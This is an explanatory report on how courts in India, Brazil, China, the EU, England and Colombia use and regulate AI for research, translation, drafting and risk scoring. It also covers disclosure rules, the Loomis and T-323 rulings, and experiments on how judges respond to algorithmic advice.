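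The best-known product is SUPACE, the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency. Chief Justice S. A. Bobde launched it in April 2021 and said that it would leave decisions to judges. It was supposed to extract facts and dates from a case file, answer a judge's questions about the file and search for precedents, much as Brazil's Logos does now. It was still not in general use in March 2025, when the law ministry told parliament in a written answer that SUPACE was experimental and that the court would need more powerful processors before introducing it widely. The 2021 launch was therefore an announcement rather than a deployment, although some accounts date India's use of AI in judging from it.

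The National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, developed a newer tool, the Legal Research Analysis Assistant (LegRAA), to help judges with legal research. On 31 July 2026 the law minister, Arjun Ram Meghwal, told the lower house of parliament that LegRAA was in pilot testing, according to IANS' *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026). Digital Courts 2.1, a case management platform that also lets judges dictate orders and translate text, was in pilot testing too. IANS gives no accuracy figures for either tool and doesn't mention SUPACE, so it is unclear whether LegRAA has overtaken it.

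A pilot is the right time to test a research tool because judges don't yet depend on it. The developers could collect a few hundred legal questions, have experienced lawyers list the rulings that matter for each one, and measure what share of those rulings the tool finds. They would learn much less by asking judges whether they like the tool, though that would be easier.

### Translation and transcription

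SUVAS, the Supreme Court's translation software, has had far more practical use. The court introduced it in November 2019 to translate judgments between English, its working language, and Indian languages. It has since published tens of thousands of translated judgments, which people check before publication. Even an imperfect translation may give litigants who don't read English their first chance to read why they lost.

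Legal language is especially hard for translation software because many ordinary words have a second, legal meaning. Supreme Court orders often open with "leave granted", which means that the court allows an appeal to proceed. Software that uses only the common meaning of "leave" could translate the phrase as approval for a holiday. Most readers would notice that error, but a mistranslated "may" or "shall", or a lost negation, can produce a fluent sentence that misstates what the court ordered.

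The English version of a judgment remains the authentic one, and the court provides the translation only to help the litigant understand it, so a bad translation can't change the judgment. It can still mislead someone into missing a deadline or giving up an appeal. The rule offers less protection when a witness statement or a lower court's record reaches the judge only in English translation, because an error in it can affect the ruling itself.

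No error rate for SUVAS appears to be public. Measuring one would take care, because serious mistakes could be rare and still matter. When a checker finds no errors in a random sample of n items, the highest plausible error rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/n. If a translator read 300 randomly chosen paragraphs and found none with a reversed meaning, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, if errors were independent, a judgment of 100 paragraphs would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one.

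India's Supreme Court has also used AI to transcribe some hearings live since February 2023, starting with cases before its constitution benches, and has let the lawyers check the transcripts. Kerala's High Court told the state's trial courts to use a speech-recognition tool called Adalat AI for witness testimony from November 2025. Transcription is a support task, but it matters because an appeal court usually knows a witness only through the written record. Errors are best corrected while the witness is still in the room and can say what they meant.

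### Kerala's policy

In July 2025 the Kerala High Court issued an AI policy for judges, their staff, interns and law clerks in the state's district courts. It bars them from using AI to reach findings, remedies, orders or judgments. For permitted tasks they should use only approved tools, and the policy warns against cloud services such as ChatGPT because confidential case material could leave the court's control.

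Staff must check everything an approved tool produces, including legal citations, and a judge or qualified translator must verify translations. Checking citations matters because Indian courts have already issued orders that rely on invented cases. Each court must record every use of AI, including which tool was used and how a human verified the result. Anyone who notices a fault in an approved tool reports it to the district's principal court, which passes the report to the High Court's technology staff.

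High courts in India supervise the district judges of their state, so Kerala's can enforce this policy through disciplinary proceedings. But breaches are hard to detect, because a judge who pastes a file into a chatbot on a private phone leaves no trace in the court's systems and is unlikely to mention it in the record. Where the workload is heavy and the official tool is weak or missing, some people will probably use an unofficial one. The ban would be easier to follow if judges had good enough approved tools, which is one reason the outcome of the LegRAA pilot matters.

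The required records could be more valuable than the ban. If courts fill them in honestly, the High Court could count how often human checkers corrected a translation or removed a citation for each tool and kind of task.

### The Supreme Court's draft

On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court published draft regulations on AI in the judiciary for public comment. They would prohibit using AI to reach decisions (Bakshi, 2026, *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback*). Mehta and Nayak's subtitle describes the change as a move from institutional experimentation to a national framework. But the draft does not bind judges, and India's courts have considerable independence over how they use AI. The minister told parliament in July that the policies of the Supreme Court and of each high court determine how AI may be used, so a national prohibition would have to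 work alongside rules like Kerala's.

The effect of a ban on using AI to reach decisions would depend on what counts as reaching one. Take an Indian version of the passenger's claim, in which the airline blames a storm. If a judge asks a language model who should win, the ban clearly applies. If the judge asks for earlier rulings about storms, it presumably doesn't. A request to summarise the weather evidence falls between the two. The judge has asked only for a summary, but the model might answer that the airline has shown there was a storm, which is a finding of fact. Kerala's policy seems to cover this case because it explicitly mentions findings, while a rule that covered only the final outcome would not.

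A broad ban also has drawbacks. If judges had to avoid any output that might influence a finding, they could hardly use summaries or translations at all, and litigants would lose whatever speed or access these tools provide. A narrow ban keeps those benefits but lets AI influence the ruling a good deal. It might be more workable to let AI organise and translate material but require the judge to base every finding on the original document and cite the page. Another judge could check that citation in a minute or two, whereas nobody can tell from the ruling alone whether a model influenced the judge's thinking.

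### Two ways to limit the risk

Estonia lets software perform an act with legal force, but only for small, fixed debts that nobody disputes, and the debtor can take the case to a judge. India's official tools can be used in any kind of case, including serious criminal ones, but they are allowed only to help with tasks surrounding the decision.

In Estonia the main safeguard is the debtor, who knows whether the claim is true and has a reason to object. This is better than relying on a busy official to check thousands of similar forms. It fails when the debtor doesn't understand the claim or is too overwhelmed by debt to open the letter, which is probably common among people pursued by creditors. The harm is limited and mostly reversible. Under the code's general rules, a creditor who has enforced an order must return the money if a court later sets the order aside.

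India relies on a judge or translator to check the output. These professionals are present in every case, even when the litigant has no lawyer. But like the analysts who check VICTOR's suggestions, they may not notice what the tool left out. The possible harm is also larger, because a mistranslated witness statement in a murder trial could send someone to prison for years, even though the software was used only for support.

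The Estonian approach also suits only a small part of what courts do. Most criminal cases, custody disputes and contested claims can't be reduced to a few comparisons, and in many of them silence should not count as agreement. The approach already gets harder with child maintenance, which a parent in Estonia can claim through the payment-order procedure. The other parent must give reasons from a fixed list, such as having already paid or living with the child, rather than simply object. A parent who says they can't afford the sum must also submit evidence of their income and property. If the parent doesn't substantiate the objection, the court issues the order.

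Requiring reasons for an objection makes sense because the child needs the money now, and a parent could otherwise easily object just to delay payment. But someone has to read the objection and judge whether it is good enough, which can't be done by comparing numbers. If a court gave that task to a language model to save time, its output would determine which parents get to see a judge.

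## Who oversees court AI, and can a litigant find out that it was used?

Of the countries described so far, Brazil has the most detailed rules for AI in courts. The CNJ adopted them in March 2025 as Resolution 615 (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*, 2025), which has 47 articles and an annex that sorts uses by risk. The resolution took effect in July 2025, and courts had until March 2026 to bring existing systems into line. The Supreme Federal Court is outside the CNJ's authority, so the rules don't bind it when it runs VICTOR or MARIA.

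Resolution 615 replaced Resolution 332, which the CNJ passed in 2020 with case-management software in mind. The older rules already made courts register their models on Sinapses and abandon a model if they couldn't remove a discriminatory bias. They discouraged AI in criminal cases but didn't ban it. The new rules add risk classes, a list of banned uses, impact assessments, a national committee and a chapter on language models.

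### Banned, high-risk and low-risk uses

The table applies the resolution's classes to the airline case from the first section. The examples are hypothetical but closely follow the wording of the rules.

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Labels the petition "air transport" or summarises the file | Low risk |
| Finds a relevant precedent, or warns that a draft departs from the court's usual rulings | Low risk |
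| Drafts the judgment from the judge's instructions | Low risk |
| Assesses whether the airline's weather report proves there was a storm | High risk |
| Works out how much the passenger's distress is worth | High risk |
| Ranks passengers by their past behaviour to judge whether their claims are plausible | Banned |
| Reads a witness's emotions from their face | Banned |

Software is also high-risk if it looks for behaviour patterns in people or groups, classifies facts as crimes, or uses facial recognition to monitor behaviour. Facial recognition of this kind needs the national committee's permission in advance.

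Article 10 contains the bans. Courts may not develop or use systems that:

- leave no room for a person to review or change the result
- assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending in the reasons for a ruling, or build personal profiles to support decisions in labour cases
- rank people by behaviour, social situation or personality to judge the merits of their case or the plausibility of their rights or testimony
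- use biometric patterns to recognise emotions

An English translation of the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) omits the ban on profiling in labour cases. Foreign readers could therefore miss a rule that matters in Brazil, where labour courts use the AI tools ChatJT and Galileu.

Some systems, such as Atalaia, the CNJ's own system for identifying abusive lawsuits, could fall on either side of a ban. A system like this that flags a petition because it is a copy of 500 others is comparing documents, but one that flags our passenger for having sued three airlines before comes close to ranking a person by behaviour to decide whether the claim is plausible. A classifier that learns from past cases could easily pick up both signals, so its developers would have to test whether it uses a person's history of suing.

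The distinction that affects most cases is between drafting and deciding. Using AI to draft text for a ruling is low-risk if the judge gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and supervises and finalises the text. Using it to decide how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. A drafting tool can do either. If the judge tells it to reject a claim for distress because the delay was short, it is drafting. But if the judge uploads the file and asks for a judgment, it is also deciding, because it has to determine whether the delay justifies compensation.

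However, courts classify systems, not each request a judge types. A court could in good faith register a drafting tool as low-risk while some of its judges use it in the high-risk way. The annex also treats a preparatory task as low-risk even if it prepares for a high-risk one. A summary of the weather evidence would therefore be low-risk, although it may determine what the judge believes about the storm. This supports Barboza and Buss's complaint that the CNJ's rules leave decisive stages of judging outside control.

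### Registration, assessment and monitoring

The court that builds or buys a system decides its risk class, preferably during testing, and must register the system on Sinapses. For a low-risk system, the court enters a few basic facts before launch, such as the system's purpose and whether the court built or bought it. The court must register a high-risk system before development starts and update the entry with every major version.

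High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment, a continuing study of how the system affects people's fundamental rights and what the court will do to prevent harm. If a court wanted software to estimate compensation for distress, for example, the assessment might examine whether past awards were lower for poorer passengers, since the software would learn from those awards. Where possible, the public should take part, and representatives of the bar, prosecutors and public defenders should follow the work and see the reports. The court must publish the conclusions on Sinapses, though the public summary may leave out confidential or proprietary details.

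Before launching a high-risk system, the court must also explain in plain language how the system works, set up automatic logs and record how much human supervision went into the results. Several of these duties, including those on representative training data, logs and explanations, apply only where technically possible. The exception is understandable, because nobody can explain a large language model's output the way they can explain a simple classifier's, by listing its word weights. But it also lets a court comply with the duty to explain while explaining very little.

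If a licence prevents a court from sharing source code or databases, the court doesn't have to deposit them on Sinapses, but it must name the models, versions and suppliers. An outside researcher could use that information to test the same commercial model, but not the court's instructions to it or the documents it retrieves.

After launch, high-risk systems need regular audits and continuous monitoring, while low-risk ones need periodic review. Courts must report an adverse event, its causes and the corrections they made to the national committee within 72 hours. An adverse event is an incident that harms the system's operation, data security or the provision of services. A data leak qualifies, and a signed ruling with an invented precedent probably does too. A clerk who spots an invented precedent in a draft and deletes it may reasonably think there is nothing to report. Reports of these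 near misses would be valuable because near misses are more common than errors that reach a ruling and reveal the same faults.

### The national committee

The resolution created a National Committee on Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary with 14 full members. CNJ councillors, judges, court staff and judicial schools can vote. The bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society can speak but not vote, so the people most likely to represent our passenger can't block a decision. The CNJ's full council can review or overturn the committee's decisions.

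The committee can move a system into a higher risk class and order an impact assessment, either on its own initiative or after a request that gives reasons. This power is the main protection against courts that choose the lower class to avoid work. The committee also sets the method and frequency of audits and can set a deadline for correcting a breach. Each year it must publish its evaluation of the courts' systems, including the results of audits and impact assessments.

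The committee's 14 members can supervise only a limited amount of work, especially since most of them have other jobs. The CNJ's last count listed 157 projects. If the committee spent one working day on each, it would need more than seven months, and a day is not long enough to check a sample of drafts against the case files. In practice, the committee depends on what courts enter on Sinapses.

### Judges who bring their own chatbot

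Judges and staff may use commercial language models to support their decisions, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court offers no AI tool of its own, a judge may take out a private subscription under certain conditions:

- the judge must have training in the tool's limits and risks
- the supplier may not train its models on the court's data
- the judge may not enter confidential documents unless they are anonymised or otherwise properly protected
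- the judge may not use the tool for anything in the high-risk or banned classes

The judge must also report the use to the court, which passes the information to the committee. The committee can restrict a product to low-risk tasks or forbid it if its terms of use threaten the confidentiality of the data.

Under the last condition in the list, a judge with a private subscription may ask for a draft that rejects the claim for distress, but may not ask whether the claim should succeed. The two requests can differ by a single sentence, and the court can't see either on a private account. Permitting private subscriptions therefore relies on judges to report themselves, but it still seems better than a complete ban, because a judge who is allowed to use a chatbot has less reason to hide it.

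### Who gives the order to stop?

Courts must discontinue any system that comes under a ban while in use, and record the reasons and measures on Sinapses so that the committee can help prevent similar cases. They must also discontinue any system whose discriminatory bias they can't remove. If a system is too opaque, they must correct it where technically possible, and may discontinue it if that fails.

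The resolution doesn't specify who gives the order. The court that runs the system is the obvious candidate, since it has to monitor for banned uses. But it may also have built the software, trained hundreds of staff on it and reported its output as a success. The committee can set a deadline for correction, and the CNJ's full council could intervene if the court ignored it. This chain of command is workable, but each step depends on someone noticing the problem.

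The rules have also become easier to ignore. Resolution 332 provided for investigating and, where appropriate, punishing those responsible for AI that broke its rules. Under Article 40 of Resolution 615, the committee monitors breaches "sem caráter disciplinar" (without a disciplinary character), though it may pass a case to the body that handles discipline. The resolution sets no fines, does not invalidate a ruling because a judge broke the rules on AI, and sets no penalty for missing the 72-hour deadline. It does allow the CNJ to give awards or priority for funding to courts that collaborate.

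A monitor who can't punish courts may learn more about their mistakes. Airlines encourage pilots to report mistakes by promising not to punish most honest errors, and a court may likewise be more willing to report a faulty summary if nobody loses a job over it. But this is no reason to spare a court that conceals a fault.

The old punishment clause may have had little effect. It was in force in 2024, when a judge signed the ChatGPT draft described in the first section, and no punishment in that case has become public.

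The best evidence of compliance with the new rules comes from the CNJ's November 2025 survey. Only 31 percent of responding courts reported automatically recording generative AI's contribution to decisions, although the duty to do so had taken effect four months earlier. The other courts weren't necessarily breaking the rules, because the transition period for existing systems had four months left. A new survey could show whether more courts kept these records after the deadline.

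### Inspection and shutdown in China, the EU and England

| Rules | Who may inspect a system | Who may stop it | Status for courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | The court and the national committee; bar, prosecutors and defenders can see reports | The court, with the CNJ above it | In force since July 2025 |
| China, 2022 opinions | "Relevant authoritative entities", not named | Users, for their own use | Judicial policy since December 2022 |
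| EU AI Act | National supervisory authorities | The provider, the court or the authority | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 |
| England and Wales, position statement | A steering group chaired by a judge | The steering group, before a new tool or use proceeds | Judicial policy since October 2026 |

In China, the main text is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and its results are for reference only. Systems must be open to examination, evaluation and registration. Courts should also use ethics reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments, through bodies such as an AI ethics council. The opinions set target dates of 2025 and 2030 for developing court AI, but no deadlines for these reviews. They don't classify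 systems by risk, set penalties or give litigants access to the reviews.

All users have the right to decline AI assistance and stop using it at any time. A judge can therefore close a drafting tool, and a litigant can presumably leave a court's chatbot, but the litigant can't use this right to stop the judge from using AI. The right also gives judges little protection from deviation warnings, because a judge who ignores the software still has to deal with the superior who receives the alert.

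In March 2026 Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, presented its annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). In the report's one sentence on AI in judging, the court says that courts will develop it steadily and cautiously, keep it in an assistive role, and treat judges as the only people who can bear judicial responsibility. The last point means that judges cannot blame the software and must answer for errors in a system such as 206, whose supplier keeps its algorithms secret.

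The work report also says the SPC is moving the courts' separate information systems onto one national platform, a change that may matter more for oversight. Eight regions, including Zhejiang and Sichuan, have tested the platform for more than six months. The SPC expects it to shift supervision from checks after the event to warnings while a case is still open. A central platform would make it much easier to find out which courts use a faulty tool and to switch it off everywhere. It would also spread any fault to every court and give the SPC a closer view of each judge's work.

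The Chinese authorities can enforce rules on court staff when they choose to. In 2025 they disciplined 995 local court staff and 9 at the Supreme People's Court for abusing their power over trials or enforcement. The work report gives no comparable figure for misuse of AI.

The European Union has the only rules in the table that carry large fines. Its AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. There are exceptions for software that does something minor, such as a narrow procedural or preparatory task. These exceptions closely resemble Brazil's low-risk list, and the same arguments about summaries will probably arise.

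Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and make it possible for a person to override or stop it. A court that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if it poses a serious risk. National authorities can demand documents and, in some circumstances, source code, and can force a provider to withdraw a dangerous system. They may not interfere with judicial work, so an authority could act against a drafting tool that invents precedents but couldn't overturn a ruling that cites one. Providers that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its own public bodies.

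None of this applies to courts yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation that delayed them entered into force, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for the group that includes court systems will now start on 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. No authority has been able to enforce these rules yet, so nobody can say how well the act works in court.

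Even then, the act won't cover software that only executes rules written by people, so Estonia's payment-order system probably falls outside it. That system can issue an enforceable order without a judge, while an AI research assistant that never decides anything may count as high-risk. Legislators were mainly concerned with systems whose behaviour is hard to predict, but a badly written rule can cost a debtor just as much money when its effects are predictable.

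England and Wales require AI tools to be approved before judges use them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, promises a "cautious but positive" approach. Scottish Legal News' *England* summarises the safeguards. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, discretion or assessment of evidence. Approved tools must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. A steering group under Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, assesses each new product or use before it can proceed.

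The English judiciary has also piloted AI for summaries, transcripts, chronologies and other lower-risk tasks, and measured how reliable the outputs were and how much human checking they needed. Running pilots before buying a tool is sensible, because a court that finds that checking a summary takes as long as writing one can decide not to buy it.

The position statement is policy, though, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's older *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) calls its advice "some suggestions for minimising" the risks. Birss's group can refuse to approve a tool but, like Kerala's High Court, will struggle to detect private use.

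### Does a ruling have to mention AI?

Brazil's Resolution 615 lets the judge decide whether to tell litigants, in the text of a ruling, that generative AI was used to help write it. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically, for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

Courts do have to tell the public, in plain-language notices and guides, that they use AI in their services. The main screen of an electronic case system must also list the models the system uses, with their versions and Sinapses codes. Our passenger can therefore find out that the court has a drafting tool, but not whether the tool drafted the judgment.

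A litigant can learn almost nothing about whether a judge used AI from a ruling that doesn't mention it. According to the CNJ data reported by Motta, 5.5 percent of judges systematically disclose their use of AI. Suppose that judges use AI in half of all rulings and that only this 5.5 percent ever mention it. Out of 1,000 rulings, 500 would involve AI, and about 27 of those would contain a notice. AI would also have been used in 473 of the remaining 973, or 49 percent, so a litigant who finds no notice would lower their estimate only from 50 percent to 49.

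Supporters of the judge's discretion can point out that clerks have long drafted rulings without being named, and that the parties judge the reasons on their merits. Under the first version of the English guidance, from December 2023, judges likewise didn't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. A notice could also encourage losing parties to appeal over the software even when the ruling is correct. The CNJ seems to have worried about this, because its rules promote transparency only as long as it doesn't harm the efficiency or credibility of judicial decisions.

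The comparison with clerks has a weakness, because a clerk who misreads the file usually leaves signs of confusion, while a language model can write a fluent account of a document it never received. A passenger who knows that software summarised the file has more reason to check whether the summary included the photo of the boarding pass.

Since the court must keep the record, I think it should let the parties see the part that concerns their own case. The entry could be short, for example "AI summarised the file and drafted the reasons after the judge chose the outcome". The court could leave out routine uses such as spellchecking, so that readers don't learn to ignore the entries. Disclosure would probably cause some pointless appeals, but an appeal court can dismiss an objection that identifies no error.

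Lawyers face stricter disclosure rules than judges in at least one Chinese court. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the Maritime Court of Xiamen ruled in 2025 that lawyers must fully disclose their use of AI in civil proceedings, and later issued guidelines for everyone who takes part in a case. The SPC's opinions require courts to explain the features and limits of their AI products, but don't require a judge to mention AI in a judgment. An invented citation from a lawyer can mislead a judge, but the judge has time to check it. One in the judgment itself is harder to undo, so it is odd to ask judges for less openness.

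### How far could the passenger get?

Suppose our passenger in Brazil loses, and the judgment describes a storm on a day that was clear. The passenger now suspects that a machine wrote it.

The passenger could appeal immediately on the ordinary ground that the judgment gets the facts wrong. Brazil's constitution requires judges to give reasons and makes a ruling void without them, whether a person or software wrote the draft. An appeal is the best remedy for an error visible in the text, and it doesn't require any information about the software.

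It works less well for hidden errors. If a triage system put the claim in the wrong group, or a search tool left out the most helpful precedent, the judgment may still look reasonable. To challenge the tool, the passenger would want the log, the summary the judge read and the list of cases the search returned. The resolution includes contestability among its principles and defines it as the possibility of questioning and reviewing AI results. But it sets out no procedure for a party to demand these documents, and no deadline for a court to answer.

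The resolution gives access to institutions instead. The bar, public lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders can obtain audit and monitoring reports and information about a system's settings. If there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the bar, the prosecutors and other authorised bodies can also read its impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit. A bar association can afford an expert, and it can collect complaints from a thousand passengers and see a pattern that none of them could see alone.

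However, the right to read the impact assessment may be useless for drafting tools, because courts must do these assessments only for high-risk systems. An institution also needs signs of a violation before it can ask for an assessment, and these are scarce when rulings don't mention AI.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will give litigants a more direct right. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the role of a high-risk system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right depends on the high-risk category, so litigants probably can't rely on it before December 2027. It also covers only decisions based on the system's output. A court could answer that the judge read the summary but based the decision on the file, and the litigant would have trouble proving otherwise.

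### Loomis and the secret formula

Two well-known rulings deal with defendants or patients who did know about the software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a person will commit another crime. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to prison.

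Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS in his sentencing violated due process because the company treated the formula as a trade secret, so nobody could check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that COMPAS scores people based on the behaviour of groups and takes sex into account.

The court rejected the challenge. It noted that Loomis could see the scores and check the answers and public records used to produce them. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons that independently supported the sentence. But the court barred judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to explain which other factors support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about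 whether the program wrongly rates minority offenders as higher-risk.

Checking the inputs to a COMPAS score doesn't reveal whether the formula makes sense. Loomis could have corrected a record of an arrest that never happened, but he had no way to find out whether the formula gave far too much weight to a real arrest from ten years earlier. The most important test would have been for a defence lawyer to change that one answer and see whether the score fell from high to medium, but this required access to the formula, which the company withheld for commercial reasons.

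The restrictions are also hard to enforce. A judge may sincerely cite the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record as independent reasons, even though the score has already influenced how serious both seemed. In Brazil, the Article 10 ban on predicting reoffending in the reasons for a ruling would probably cover the same use of COMPAS. With a ban, courts don't have to separate the score from the other reasons, but they also lose whatever useful information a good risk estimate contains.

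### Colombia's Constitutional Court on ChatGPT

The other case began when a family in Colombia asked a health insurer to waive fees for treating a child with autism. In January 2023 a labour judge in Cartagena ruled for the child on appeal and quoted ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024.

The court found no violation of due process, because the judge had already reached the decision and worked out the reasons for it before turning to ChatGPT, so the software had not replaced the judge. The court treated this sequence, which the Shenzhen courts also describe, as a legal safeguard. But the sequence can be difficult to prove, because a judge who consulted the model first could put the paragraphs in the same order.

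The court went further than the case required and set out principles for all judges. Judges may not let AI replace their own reasoning or assessment of evidence. They must verify its output, protect personal data and be transparent about how they used AI, so that the parties can object. The court also ordered the council that administers Colombia's courts to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2024. India's draft regulations have a similar core rule that no outcome may rest on an algorithm alone, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026).

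T-323 has the clearest disclosure rule of those described here, since it treats openness as a duty the judge owes the parties. But it still relies on judges to disclose their own use of AI. The Constitutional Court could examine the Cartagena judgment because the judge had printed ChatGPT's answers in it, and Loomis could object because the scores were in the sentencing report. A judge who pastes a chatbot's answer into a ruling without saying so breaks the Colombian principles, but the parties could complain only if they recognised the chatbot's work.

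## Do judges check what the machine proposes?

Almost every court described so far relies on a person to catch the software's mistakes. This works only if the person looks closely enough to notice them, and the CNJ has warned that review can become a formality. Researchers have tested how judges respond to algorithmic advice, mostly in bail decisions, and have recently begun testing how judges and law students work with language models.

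### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A judge may accept a wrong suggestion, such as a draft that rejects our passenger's claim because of a storm that never happened. Or the judge may overlook something because the software didn't mention it, such as a boarding pass missing from the summary. Even a diligent judge can make these mistakes, because someone who has read 200 good summaries has reason to expect the next one to be good too, and has other work to do.

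Anchoring, which Wu and Lin observed among Shanghai's prosecutors, can affect even a judge who checks the draft. People tend to adjust away from the first number they see, but not far enough. Suppose a judge who read the file alone would award the passenger 3,000 reais for distress. If the draft proposes 8,000, the judge may think this too generous and cut it to 6,000, which is still twice what the award would have been without the draft. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced their decisions, so legal training evidently doesn't remove the effect.

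A fluent draft is harder to check than a label. The label "air transport" makes one claim, which a clerk can check by glancing at the petition. A five-page draft may contain 60 statements about facts, dates and law, and the reader also has to work out what is missing. The draft also gives reasons, so a reader who would question a bare "claim rejected" may accept it when a good paragraph explains why.

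*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* reports that all the model-written judgments for the Polish appeal chamber's exam named a panel of three members, although the case scenario had only one. This is the kind of standard detail that a busy reader skips. The examiners also knew that AI had written the judgments, whereas a judge who receives a draft from a clerk may not know that AI wrote it.

### A randomised trial of risk scores

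The best-known experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a hearing soon after an arrest, a court official called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or to require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioners saw a risk score in a randomly selected half of these hearings.

The score, the Public Safety Assessment, is based on age and criminal history. It rates the person's risk of missing a court date and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. A fixed formula then recommends a signature bond or cash bail. Commissioners also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job and family, as *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains.

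In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. They could calculate the recommendation in every case, even when the commissioner never saw it.

| | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Formula recommended cash bail, commissioner chose a signature bond | 57% of 344 | 48% of 335 |
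| Formula recommended a signature bond, commissioner chose cash bail | 15% of 599 | 11% of 613 |

Commissioners agreed with the software's recommendation 76 percent of the time when they saw it and 70 percent of the time when they didn't, so seeing it raised agreement by only about 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval: roughly 2 to 10). Without a similar comparison, the rate at which a court's judges accept a tool's suggestions doesn't show whether they are deferring to it.

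Whether the decisions improved is harder to measure, because nobody knows what a person who had to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation offers a way around this. Count as errors the people who got a signature bond and offended, and those who got cash bail but would not have offended on a signature bond. The second group is unobservable, but:

cash bail and would not have offended = all who would not have offended − signature bond and did not offend

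The experiment's two halves were split at random, so the first term on the right should be the same in both, apart from chance. Subtracting one half's error rate from the other's removes that term and leaves only observable numbers. On this measure, showing the score made no significant difference to accuracy. Following the formula alone would have tended to be worse than leaving the decision to the commissioners, largely because it would have required cash bail from more people who would not have offended.

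Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score and 58 percent when the commissioner didn't. Most of those who didn't get a signature bond got cash bail of 500 dollars or less. New crimes followed in 28 percent of all cases with the score and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness didn't change significantly.

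Griffin and colleagues' best guesses are that the score separated high and low risks poorly, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of the people arrested. If the second guess is right, even a perfect score could have achieved little, and the trial can't show how well commissioners rejected bad advice, because their decisions seldom affected the result.

The county started providing the score in all eligible cases before these results were available. The change took effect on 3 January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019). Commissioners who see a score every time might come to respond to it differently. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how such changes would alter the measured effect.

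### Judges who override, and judges who override well

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city overrode 18 percent of their software's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges, who overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of recommendations to detain one. The advice still had an effect, since the share of defendants released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

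Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random. Being more lenient than the software isn't a mistake in itself, so the researchers compared each judge with how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they used the results of other judges, to whom the court had assigned similar cases more or less at random. On average, judges' discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent.

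The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the score included. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

These findings suggest that overrides are not proof of careful review. A court that counted only how often these judges disagreed with the software would have concluded that human oversight was working well.

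The two studies tested different tools against different standards, so their seemingly conflicting findings about whether the software or the official decides better aren't directly comparable. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail more often than commissioners imposed it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues counted each unnecessary cash bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues held the share of people released constant. Neither result justifies a general rule that judges should follow the software or override it.

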